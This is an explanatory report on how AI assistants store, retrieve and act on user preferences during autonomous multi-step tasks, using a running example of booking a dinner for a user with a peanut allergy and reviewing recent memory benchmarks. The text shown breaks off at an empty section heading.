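# Personalisation and autonomous multi-step tasks in general-purpose AI assistants

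## How an AI assistant that remembers and acts is built

A general-purpose AI assistant is a product that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. For the first few years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, assistants usually only answered what users typed or said. They now also keep notes on individual users and use other software to book tables, buy groceries, write emails and sort files. Personalisation means changing what the assistant says or does to suit one user, based on what that user has told it or what it has inferred. When companies call an assistant an "agent", they mean that it can carry out a task of many steps with little supervision.

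A user might ask an assistant for a cookie recipe in spring and mention a peanut allergy in passing. In autumn, the same user might ask it to book dinner for six on Friday and pay the $120 deposit, without mentioning the allergy again. To handle the booking well, the assistant needs several pieces of software, only one of which is the language model.

### What the model can see

The model takes in text and produces text, but it can take in only a limited amount at one time, called the context window. Everything that affects the next reply must fit in this window, including the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and any notes about the user. A window can be large enough to hold several long novels. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has room for a million tokens (fragments of words), according to the newsletter writer Linas.

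Even a window of that size does not give the model a lasting memory. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. The company runs the same model for many people, and when the conversation about cookies ends, the model usually keeps nothing from it. Even within one conversation, the surrounding software typically supplies the earlier messages again each time the user writes a new one. Companies may train later models on what users have typed, but training on a vast number of conversations is a poor way to store a detail about one person, such as an allergy.

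The remembering therefore happens in the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness stores information about the user, called "memory" in these products, outside the model in a file or database, and later puts some of it back into the context window. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, keeps each user's data on a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in a data centre, and sends limited data out of it when the model has to run. A note about peanuts would sit on that machine, and the model would receive it only if the harness sent it.

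### How text turns into action

A model that produces only text cannot book a table by itself. The harness therefore puts a list of tools in the context window, with a description of each and a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, it makes a tool call. For the dinner, the call might name a restaurant search and specify Friday, seven o'clock and six people. The harness recognises the format, checks that the user allows this tool, runs the search and adds the results to the window. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model writes an ordinary message instead of another call, or when the harness stops it, for instance to wait for the user.

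A little notation makes the dependence plain. Let cₜ be the text in the context window at step t. The model M produces an output aₜ = M(cₜ), outside software returns a result oₜ, and the next window is cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ, where the plus sign means writing one text after another. Leaving aside some randomness in the choice of words, M has no other input. The allergy can influence the choice of restaurant at step t only if it is somewhere in cₜ. (On long tasks the text outgrows the window and the harness has to shorten it, which gives a note a second chance to vanish.)

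OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists four kinds of tools: a visual browser for sites made for people, a text browser for plain reading, a terminal for typed commands, and direct access to other programs' APIs. The agent could fetch a calendar through an API, then click through a booking form in the visual browser.

Many tools need a connector, a link that gives the assistant access to an outside account. Connectors differ in what they let the assistant do. At its launch, ChatGPT agent could use connectors to read an inbox or find a free calendar slot, but the user had to log in through the agent's browser before it could change anything on those sites. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a beta feature that links bank, card and loan accounts so users can see their balances and ask about their spending. Muse users decide whether the agent may only read their email or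 also send it. Meta's engineers wrote detailed instructions, which they call skills, for each connector, and Sheasha adds that Muse can write its own connectors for services that have a suitable interface. Muse can also start subagents, which are further loops that each work on a part of the job.

### The dinner, step by step

When the request for Friday arrives, the harness searches its stored notes on this user, finds "peanut allergy" and places it in the context window with the request and the list of tools. The model requests Friday's calendar through a connector, and the result shows that the evening is free from seven. It then calls a restaurant search, which returns several places with a table for six. The model skips a satay house, opens an Italian restaurant's menu in the browser and fills in the booking form, noting the allergy under "special requests".

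The form requires a $120 payment, so the harness pauses the loop and prompts the user for approval, which is permission for this particular action before the assistant takes it. The user taps yes and the payment goes through. The confirmation number is added to the context window as another result, and the model writes a short message giving the place and time.

Suppose the search through the notes had missed the entry, perhaps because the harness had filed it under baking. The mistake would have happened before the model produced any text, and every later step could still work. The calendar would be right, the form complete and the deposit paid, and the user would receive a confirmation from the satay restaurant. An engineer reading the trajectory, the full record of the steps, would find no failed tool call.

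### Answering, acting on request, acting unprompted

An assistant can use memory without taking action. Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* gives the example of a user who asks for the name of a restaurant from last summer's trip to New York. Gemini, Google's assistant, looks it up in past chats and connected apps and answers without changing anything outside the conversation.

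Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Users of Google's Gemini app can switch from Chat, which gives information, to Tasks, which can phone businesses, book appointments and make payments, according to Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026).

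An assistant may also start work that nobody has just asked for. A model cannot start itself, so the harness starts it, either at a set time or when some event occurs, by running the loop on a prompt that software has assembled. Sheasha mentions "crons", the Unix term for scheduled jobs, among the things a Muse machine has to handle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a product that uses both kinds of trigger. Duet sends a brief every morning, and during the day it monitors the user's connected apps and writes only when something needs attention. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for the workplace chat service Slack, takes tasks from people who type its name but also monitors channels and acts on its own.

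The line between the last two categories is slightly blurred. ChatGPT agent could already repeat a finished task on a schedule, such as a metrics report every Monday. A person originally asked for that report, but weeks later there may be no one watching to notice that the underlying spreadsheet has moved.

An agent can also start a task unprompted but still need permission to finish it. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations of dots, its always-on agents, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and offers two delivery options with prices. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that once the user picks one, the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

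An assistant has to infer more when it works unprompted. If the dinner for six begins with a colleague's email, "shall we all eat on Friday?", and the assistant responds by suggesting a table, it has guessed that the user wants the dinner as well as what food would suit. The user has given no instruction against which to check the guess.

### From voice commands to background agents

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Google Assistant has been on phones since 2016, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*. Voice assistants could send a text message or switch off a lamp, and in 2018 Google demonstrated a system that phoned a restaurant to book a table. eWeek's *Google Expands Gemini on Android and Pixel With App-Running AI Feature* therefore simplifies slightly when it describes older digital assistants as advisers that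 answer questions and give reminders. But programmers had to prepare each ability separately, whereas an agent with a language model and a browser can attempt a booking form that nobody prepared it for.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined the earlier products Operator, which clicked and typed on web pages, and deep research, which read many sources and wrote up the findings. OpenAI said users could have it design and book whole dinner parties, among other tasks. Only paying customers could use it, with a limit of 400 messages a month on the Pro plan and 40 on other paid plans. To start a task, a user selected "agent mode" and described the job. OpenAI now marks the launch page as outdated.

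In early 2026 a free program called OpenClaw, by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, drew a large following among people willing to install it themselves. It ran on the user's own computer, received instructions through ordinary messaging apps, kept its memory in plain text files and checked at regular intervals whether anything needed doing. It already had most of the features that large companies sold later that year, but it gave its users little protection.

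Google came next, announcing Gemini Spark in May 2026 as a cloud agent that could work proactively across Gmail and other apps. Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* reported plans for a deeper link to the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. Google released Spark first to selected testers and then to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. Meta launched Muse on 8 September and billed it as the first personal AI agent "built for everyone", though at launch it was available only to adults in the United States.

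OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. Keverenge reports that each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, works from a browser on a separate cloud machine, and can reach over 4,000 apps through plugins. Individual subscribers needed the Pro plan and could not use dots in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Anthropic opened Duet to American Pro and Max subscribers on 21 October, as a research preview with a waiting list.

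Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that Google renamed Spark to Tasks in October, then made it free on 17 November and added the ability to phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. The free version covers six countries, with the new features starting in the United States, according to Woodward (2026) in *Put Gemini to work for you*. Within sixteen months, agents that book and buy had gone from a usage-limited feature for subscribers to a free feature in a mass-market app.

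### Why remembering and acting belong together

The request "Book dinner for six on Friday" leaves out the neighbourhood, time, price and type of food. A user who had to specify all of these might as well fill in the booking form. Stored preferences make short requests workable by supplying the missing details.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* also illustrates this with a dinner party. The agent suggests a menu, recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations, and acts on details that a person mentioned only once. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch page for dots, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot learns its user's preferences and standards over time, and proves useful by delivering finished work before the user thinks to ask for it. Both companies are describing what they want the products to do, and neither gives a figure for how often they recall the right detail at the right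 moment.

A wrong preference also does more harm when the assistant acts instead of just answering. The expected harm is roughly the chance that the assistant has the preference wrong, times the chance that nobody notices in time, times the damage if nobody does. Acting doesn't necessarily change the first factor, but it tends to raise the other two. If a chatbot recommends the satay house, the user reads the name, thinks of peanuts and picks somewhere else, but if an agent books it, the user may not look closely until Friday evening, when $120 has been spent and five guests are at the table.

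An assistant without memory would avoid some of this. It would have to ask about the allergy every time, or the user would have to state it. Some people may prefer that, but it means a longer exchange before every errand, and a user in a hurry can forget to mention an allergy too. When an assistant has memory, people learn to leave things out. After it has handled a peanut allergy reliably for months, its user is less likely to mention the allergy, so a single lapse can do more harm.

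## Recording what a user prefers

A user who has stopped mentioning a peanut allergy depends on a note that software wrote months earlier. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) divides the work behind such notes into capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance. For the allergy, the harness has to pick out a remark in a chat about cookies, save it, reconcile it with older entries, find it again when it is relevant, and retire it if it stops being true.

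### Noticing a preference and deciding to keep it

Some preferences are explicit, because the user states them, as in "I'm allergic to peanuts". Others are implicit, and software has to infer them from behaviour or context. This evidence can be ambiguous, since someone who orders five Thai takeaways in a month may like Thai food or may only live near a Thai restaurant. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of methods, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, that explicit statements are informative but sparse, which is why many systems rely on inference.

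A memory entry can begin with a user's command ("remember that I'm allergic") or with the model picking out details to save during the conversation. In ChatGPT, the model initiates nearly all entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the chat records of 80 people who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the message behind each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found that only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. A word search misses requests phrased in other ways, but it would have to miss a great many for user requests to account for a large share of entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

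In the conversations where Dash and colleagues found memories, about one in eleven of the 22,971 user messages led to an entry. OpenAI's policy is to keep details that will be useful later and leave out trivial or short-lived ones. It also excludes health information unless the user asks ChatGPT to remember it. Strictly applied, the policy would discard this user's peanut allergy because the user only mentioned it in passing, though it was the most important thing they said about food all year. In practice, 7% of the entries Dash and colleagues found contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. An assistant could ask the user once whether to keep the note about the allergy.

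### Writing the entry

A note that consists of the word "peanuts" is nearly useless, since it could record an allergy, a craving or a shopping list. A fuller entry for the invented user might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The user is allergic to peanuts |
| Source | The user's own message, in a chat about cookie recipes |
| Date | 14 April |
| Scope | Anything the user will eat, in any setting; says nothing about guests |
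| Confidence | High: stated directly, though only once |
| Status | Active |

The layout is adapted from *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives every record a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. A person or a later model can use the source to check the claim. The date helps when two entries conflict, and the scope keeps the assistant from applying the peanut restriction to all six diners.

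Most memory entries in real use seem faithful to what the user wrote. Dash and colleagues had the model GPT-4o compare each ChatGPT memory with the user's own messages. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given.

Weakly supported entries can turn a single request into a lasting preference. One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That may well be true, but someone making a playlist for a friend's party could have typed the same words. A scope field can limit the effect of such errors by recording when an entry applies. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an order for oat milk applies to a single delivery, so the record keeps the exact quantity without affecting next week's shopping.

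Entries can also record somebody else's preference as the user's. If the user writes that Priya, one of the six, doesn't eat meat, a careless extraction stores "vegetarian" and the assistant stops suggesting steakhouses to a user who loves them. Dash and colleagues found an entry recording that somebody's occupation had changed to creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. The user had asked for this person, apparently a fictional character, to have a more interesting job.

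It is hard to say how often such mix-ups occur. Lu and colleagues built ten test cases in which a user buys something, such as jasmine tea, as a gift for a relative and later wants a suggestion for themselves. The assistants nearly always suggested the same item, which the answer key marked as wrong. But the user had earlier said they liked the item, and the records correctly described the purchase as a gift, so the near-zero scores are weak evidence of misattribution.

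### Merging entries and retiring them

A careful system looks for older entries on the same subject before it writes anything. Xu and colleagues describe Mem0, a widely cited memory system in which a model chooses whether to add the new entry, update an old one, delete an old one, or do nothing. A later system, Memory-R1, learns how to choose through trial and reward. The choice can be difficult. If an existing entry mentions peanuts and the user later writes "no nuts for me, thanks", the model could widen "peanuts" to "nuts", add a second entry, or treat the remark as a loose repetition and change nothing. Keeping both statements takes one extra line and preserves the more exact one, which overwriting would lose.

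Removing an outdated entry is harder, because people rarely say that a preference has ended. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg without referring to cycling. The researchers placed both remarks in a long chat history and then gave models three kinds of prompt: a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request that assumes they do, and an ordinary request for a commuting plan. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the prompts correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%.

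Dedicated memory software mostly did no better. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the strongest existing memory system they tried. When the new remark arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

Their own prototype, CUPMEM, makes that decision when new information arrives. A model examines the older entries that the information might affect, including those on related subjects (a house move can make a recorded commute out of date), and decides whether to keep, replace or archive each one or mark it as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. This result calls for some caution because the same team wrote the test and the remedy, and the prototype still got well under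 half of the ordinary requests right. Even so, the gain is large for a model from 2024, and it came from changing when the system settles the conflict.

Outdated entries show up in other tests too. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports a manual review of 75 wrong answers from memory systems, 25 for each of three tasks. It attributes the bad recommendations mainly to preferences the system should have forgotten and to incomplete retrieval. One example involved a reader who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

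How much evidence the system should need before retiring an entry depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a user with a recorded food allergy writes "my allergist thinks I may have outgrown it". If the system keeps the entry too long, the user may miss a few dishes they could have eaten, but if it retires the entry too early, they could end up in hospital. The system should therefore keep an allergy active until the user plainly says it has gone, though it can retire a preference for window seats on much weaker evidence.

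### Where to keep the entries

Products and research systems use at least six forms of storage, and many combine several of them.

| Form | Accuracy | Cost | Openness to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | Exact, until the user forgets to revise them | The user's effort, plus space in every context window | Complete |
| Saved facts | Good for single facts; contradictions can pile up | Low | Easy to read one by one |
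| Summary profile | Can follow change; rewriting may blur details | A model must keep rewriting it | Readable, but hard to trace to a source |
| Searchable past conversations | Original wording; search may miss the passage or return an old one | Storage, plus a search for each request | Chats are readable; the choice of passage usually is not |
| Graph of linked facts | Keeps relationships and dates; extraction can introduce errors | High, often with model calls for each update | Possible, but awkward for most users |
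| Plain text files | Exact, if somebody prunes them | Low, apart from space in the window | Complete, in any text editor |

ChatGPT's history shows why a company might move from one form to another. From April 2025 it drew on both saved facts and insights gathered from past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Thurrott quotes a statement, apparently OpenAI's, that saved facts often became stale, could contradict one another and relied on users to update them by hand. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a system built on "dreaming", a background process that distils memories from chats and presents them in a summary that users can review. The Decoder describes a page with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, where users can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026,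 and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

Replacing saved memories with a memory summary made the feature less useful for some users. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", for which exact wording matters. A summary that changed "allergic to peanuts" to "careful about ingredients" would be dangerous, even though it would read smoothly.

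Text files avoid this problem because they change only when the model or the user edits them. Rijo describes Anthropic's memory tool, which gives Claude a directory and six commands for viewing and editing the files in it, while the developer's own software stores them. The files still have to fit in the context window. At the start of each session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index of its automatic memory, so the model would not initially see an allergy recorded on line 240.

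A graph stores facts as links: the user is allergic to peanuts, satay sauce contains peanuts, this restaurant serves satay. Software can follow the links from the restaurant to the allergy even though the notes about them share no words. Xu and colleagues warn that building such graphs often takes costly model calls and can lose fine detail. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 218 papers, also covers systems with separate stores for lasting facts, events and procedures. Each store can suit its contents, but searching several adds delay, and the system has to keep them consistent. This is a practical problem in ChatGPT, where OpenAI lists the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps as places where one remembered fact may be stored.

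### Finding the entry again

A store may hold thousands of entries, and the harness usually selects a few by meaning. A model converts each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers that defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The harness converts the request in the same way and compares its arrow with each entry's, usually by cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" can find a note about "daily spend limits".

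Searching stored text by similarity can miss what a task needs. "Book dinner for six on Friday" resembles "booked dinner for four last Saturday" far more than it resembles "allergic to peanuts", even though the allergy matters to the booking. Similarity also doesn't show which of two statements is newer. *StaleBench* (2026) tested retrieval on real facts that had changed over time, and the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

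An influential early answer was to combine similarity with other signals. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village of 25 characters, each with a growing list of memories that the software ranked by this sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours, on the village's clock, since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves roughly every six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the memory at its creation. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The software rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest 1, then adds them with every weight α set to 1.

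Suppose the dinner assistant used this formula and its store held three notes. It last retrieved the allergy 180 days ago, a search for pizza yesterday, and a remark about Italian lessons 14 days ago. Their importance ratings are 8, 2 and 3, and their similarities to the dinner request are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. After rescaling, the scores are:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
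| Is allergic to peanuts | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Wanted a pizza place near the office | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Is learning Italian | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The pizza search scores higher than the allergy, so if there is room for only one note, the allergy is left out. Without the recency column, the allergy would lead by 1.50 to 1.00. Retrieving a note also renews its recency, so notes that the software retrieves often keep a high recency score, while the scores of overlooked notes keep falling. This suits a village where characters need to recall that morning's conversation, but it works poorly for a medical fact.

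*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this score. Newer designs change parts of it. *MemArchitect* (2026) multiplies similarity by an age factor, Rᵏ, and sets k to 0 for facts, which makes the factor 1, so a fact's age does not lower its score. *MEMOIR* (2026) revises a memory's importance as the system uses it, whereas the 2023 rating never changed. In *Learning What to Remember* (2026), the system learns seven weights from how well it performs a later task, and uses the resulting value to decide what to store and forget as well as what to retrieve.

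Other systems use similarity only as a rough first filter. A language model then compares the request with each candidate note and judges whether the note is relevant, so it might connect a note about peanuts with a restaurant booking. This takes up to one model judgement per candidate per request, so *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) proposes storing past judgements and using them to estimate most of the new ones. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's memory service runs five searches in parallel, including exact look-ups and searches by meaning, and merges the ranked lists. For restaurant bookings, an exact look-up under "allergies" every time would be cruder than these methods but probably safer.

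### Learning from choices

People also reveal preferences by choosing. If an assistant offers two restaurants and the user picks one, the choice says something about both. The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With a separate reward function for each user u, it reads:

P(u prefers a to b, given x) = exp(rᵤ(x, a)) / [exp(rᵤ(x, a)) + exp(rᵤ(x, b))]

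Here x is the request, a and b are the options, and the reward rᵤ(x, a) is a number for how well option a suits this user. The probability that the user chooses a over b depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts rᵤ to make the user's actual choices as probable as possible.

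No single user makes enough choices to train a large reward function from scratch. Xu and colleagues describe three methods, RFM, PReF and LoRe, that learn most of the function from many users' choices. In simplified form, rᵤ(x, a) = wᵤ · φ(x, a), where the features φ are common to all users and only the short list of weights wᵤ is personal. For example, if the features are quietness and cheapness and a user's weights are 2 and 1, a restaurant that scores 0.9 for quietness and 0.2 for cheapness has a reward of 2.0. One that scores 0.3 for quietness and 0.8 for cheapness has a reward of 1.4. The model predicts that this user will pick the quieter restaurant 65% of the time. A handful of choices can be enough to estimate two weights roughly.

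A weighted sum lets any feature compensate for any other, which is sensible for noise and price. But a satay restaurant that is quiet and cheap enough can then score highest for a user with a peanut allergy. The allergy must therefore be a constraint that removes options before scoring.

What an assistant learns about a user can affect its behaviour in two ways. A company can adapt the model's weights, often by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the main model. Or the harness can add text to the context window. Knowledge in the weights doesn't have to be retrieved and takes up no space in the window, but Huang and colleagues note that changing weights takes a lot of computation and can overwrite or distort what the model had already learned. Users also find it almost impossible to check what an adapter has stored about them. Text takes effect at once, and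 anyone can read or correct it, but it works only if the harness retrieves it and the model uses it. Weights seem better suited to diffuse preferences such as tone, and text to facts that may change at any time.

### How HabitusMem handles change

HabitusMem uses both methods for different purposes. Lu and colleagues trained an adapter for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write good records, and the same adapter serves every user. Everything specific to one person remains text. For each new request, the small model reads the request and a selection of the user's raw history, then writes a short list of records for a larger model that answers or acts. The system writes this list from the history each time rather than editing old records, and marks each claim as active, superseded (the user now prefers something else) or retracted (the user asked the assistant to stop using it).

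The researchers tested HabitusMem with two larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences emerge over long histories and sometimes change. With Qwen, HabitusMem scored 53.7%, against 48.9% for the best competing memory system and 44.6% with no memory. Giving Qwen the full history raised the score to 56.9%, but used a median of 31,855 tokens, compared with 515 for HabitusMem's records. When the model had to write its own answer, an automatic judge gave HabitusMem 0.326 and the full history 0.227. Without training, the same writer reached only 39.3% on the multiple-choice questions.

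The second benchmark, VitaBench 2.0, has 771 delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 users, and each assistant attempted every task four times. HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts on 13.1% of tasks with Qwen and 12.8% with DeepSeek, compared with 13.0% and 11.0% using the full history. A version of HabitusMem that wrote plain bullet points, without evidence, scope or status, did better, at 17.3% and 13.6%. These fields helped on PersonaMem-v2, but only by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points.

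Lu and colleagues also included training examples that taught the writer to revise old claims. Leaving these out raised accuracy slightly with Qwen, from 53.7% to 54.4%, and lowered it with DeepSeek, from 48.4% to 47.3%. These results suggest that the revision examples made little difference and that most of the benefit came from learning to write records with the current request in view. Writing records this way takes computing time, because the writer must reread the history for every new request. The 5,000 test requests took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about 17 seconds each.

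A smaller set of constructed cases tested changes in preferences directly, with ten cases for each situation. When a newer preference had replaced an older one, both models answered nine of ten correctly with HabitusMem's records, and Qwen answered eight correctly with plain bullet points. When the user had withdrawn a preference without replacing it, Qwen answered one of ten correctly and DeepSeek two. The writer had marked the withdrawal in all ten records, so the errors came from how the larger models used the records.

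A withdrawn preference is awkward to record because the system may have to keep storing it in order to stop using it. In one PersonaMem-v2 example, a user asks the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture and later wants buildings to study for a renovation. Three of the four possible answers appeal to the old preference in different words. The assistant could recognise and reject all three because one record still listed modernism and marked it as retracted.

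## Using preferences at the right moment

The HabitusMem tests showed that an assistant can store the right preference and still fail to use it. It has to recognise when a preference is relevant to the task, and use it only then.

### Remembering without acting

A user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy, and the memory system records the allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment that tests whether the assistant lost the information or kept it but failed to use it.

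The study used 50 invented people with 20 preferences each, and every preference was written into a chat history in three ways. A user with hay fever, for example, either said so outright, asked for help with an email that mentioned sneezing, or talked about windy days, blossom and non-drowsy tablets. Each system processed the whole history and then took two tests in separate sessions. For hay fever, the Know test was a direct question, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test was a request for a spring picnic spot and a packing list, with no mention of hay fever. GPT-5 marked both tests. An answer passed the Act test only if it took better account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory.

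The main measure is the utilisation rate, the share of remembered preferences that the system also acted on:

utilisation = (passed both tests) / (passed the Know test)

Four of the 16 systems were models that received the entire history in their context windows. The other twelve, which ranged from plain text search to elaborate memory software, all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored highest, averaging about two-thirds across the three ways of revealing a preference. Gemini 3.1 Flash reached 57%, GPT-4o 32% and GPT-4o-mini 16.3%. Adding the memory system Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to 54.6%, so a weak model with short extracted notes did nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash, a much stronger model, did with the full history.

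An assistant honours a preference, apart from lucky guesses, only if it both recalls it and uses it:

P(honoured) = P(recalled) × P(used, if recalled)

An assistant that recalls 90% of preferences and converts two-thirds of those gets about 60% right (0.9 × 0.67). Perfect recall would add seven percentage points, while raising conversion to 90% would add 21. If a dinner depends on three such preferences and the failures are independent, the assistant gets all three right about 22% of the time.

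The way a user reveals a preference also matters a great deal. For Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were:

| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled | Used, if recalled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it as the topic of the conversation | 99.5% | 71.9% | 72% |
| Mentioned it within another task | 56.1% | 47.1% | 26% |
| Left it to be inferred from related talk | 80.9% | 52.2% | 42% |

An allergy mentioned in a chat about cookies is closest to the middle row. The systems recalled such asides less well than preferences that were never stated, probably because the asides were discussed only briefly.

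The Act test may be a little harsh, because an answer that draws on memory can't improve much on ordinary picnic advice if that advice already includes antihistamines. But this doesn't easily explain why systems used health preferences less than any other kind. An assistant can match a favourite cuisine directly to a restaurant that serves it, but to help someone with a pollen allergy, it has to connect pollen with parks.

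Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases where Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation, so that it didn't depend on search, and 31% of the failures disappeared. Next they gave it only the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", and another 53% disappeared, because the model had been unable to pick the preference out of the surrounding conversation. In the remaining 16%, or about 117 cases, the model failed to use the preference even when it was stated plainly. A clearly worded entry can therefore prevent many failures, but some would remain however much the notes improved.

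### When a preference becomes relevant halfway through

Most memory systems search their notes when the request arrives. Suppose a user asks for dinner for six on Friday, and the store contains the note "won't pay deposits that can't be refunded". The request doesn't mention deposits, so the note becomes relevant only several steps later, when the booking form requires a $120 deposit and the small print rules out refunds. A harness that searches only at the start won't retrieve the note at that point.

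An assistant can also stop using a note supplied at the start as its context window fills with menus and search results. *Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves a user's preference for Sheraton hotels and their need for a wake-up call, then books a hotel without checking whether it offers wake-up calls.

The Pulse system uses a second, smaller model to manage memory while the main model does the task. In the dinner example, the memory model would search the user's notes before the task begins and add the useful ones, including the allergy, to the request. It would then read each message from the main model, each tool call the main model proposes, and each result, deciding after each one whether to search again. The booking form mentions a deposit, so the memory model would search for notes about deposits and keep only those that are still valid, belong to this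 user or project, and bear on the decision.

Pulse can then do nothing or add a note to what the main model will read next. If the main model has proposed a tool call that hasn't run yet, Pulse can instead block the call and send back the note that conflicts with it. Here it would block the payment, and the main model would look for another restaurant or other terms. When the task is over, Pulse stores any new preferences and useful procedures.

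Constant interruptions would make such a system useless, so Zhuang and colleagues trained the memory model with reinforcement learning. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong interruption scores −1, and any other mistake scores 0. In the simplified case where the model can only interrupt or stay silent, and an interruption is right with probability p, interrupting scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and silence scores 1 − p. Interrupting therefore has the higher average score only if p is above two-thirds. Without the penalty, the threshold would be one-half.

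The trained models behaved much as this predicts. Without the penalty, the memory model interrupted 557 times and was right 68.4% of the time. With it, the model interrupted 346 times and was right 81.2% of the time, so wrong interruptions fell from about 176 to 65.

Zhuang and colleagues tested Pulse on two benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the main model. π-Bench contains long projects for five kinds of worker, including pharmacists and law trainees, and measures how complete the work is. MCP-Persona simulates personal applications such as email and social media, and measures the share of checkpoints the agent completes.

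| System | π-Bench | MCP-Persona |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem, the best separate memory system | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Best harness with built-in memory (OpenClaw on π-Bench, dsh on MCP-Persona) | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| Pulse, notes supplied only at the start | 56.4% | 33.1% |
| Pulse, notes added throughout but no blocking | 61.8% | 36.3% |
| Pulse, all features but no training | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| Pulse, complete | 71.9% | 46.4% |

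The ability to block a call added about ten points on each benchmark, more than the notes supplied along the way. A reminder is evidently much more effective when it blocks the call than when the main model can ignore it. The complete system was also faster than OpenClaw on π-Bench, taking 204 seconds per task against 276, because the main model didn't have to stop and search. OpenClaw did better on the pharmacists' tasks, scoring 88.2% against 80.9%. The complete system also missed more than half of the checkpoints on MCP-Persona.

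### Putting several preferences together

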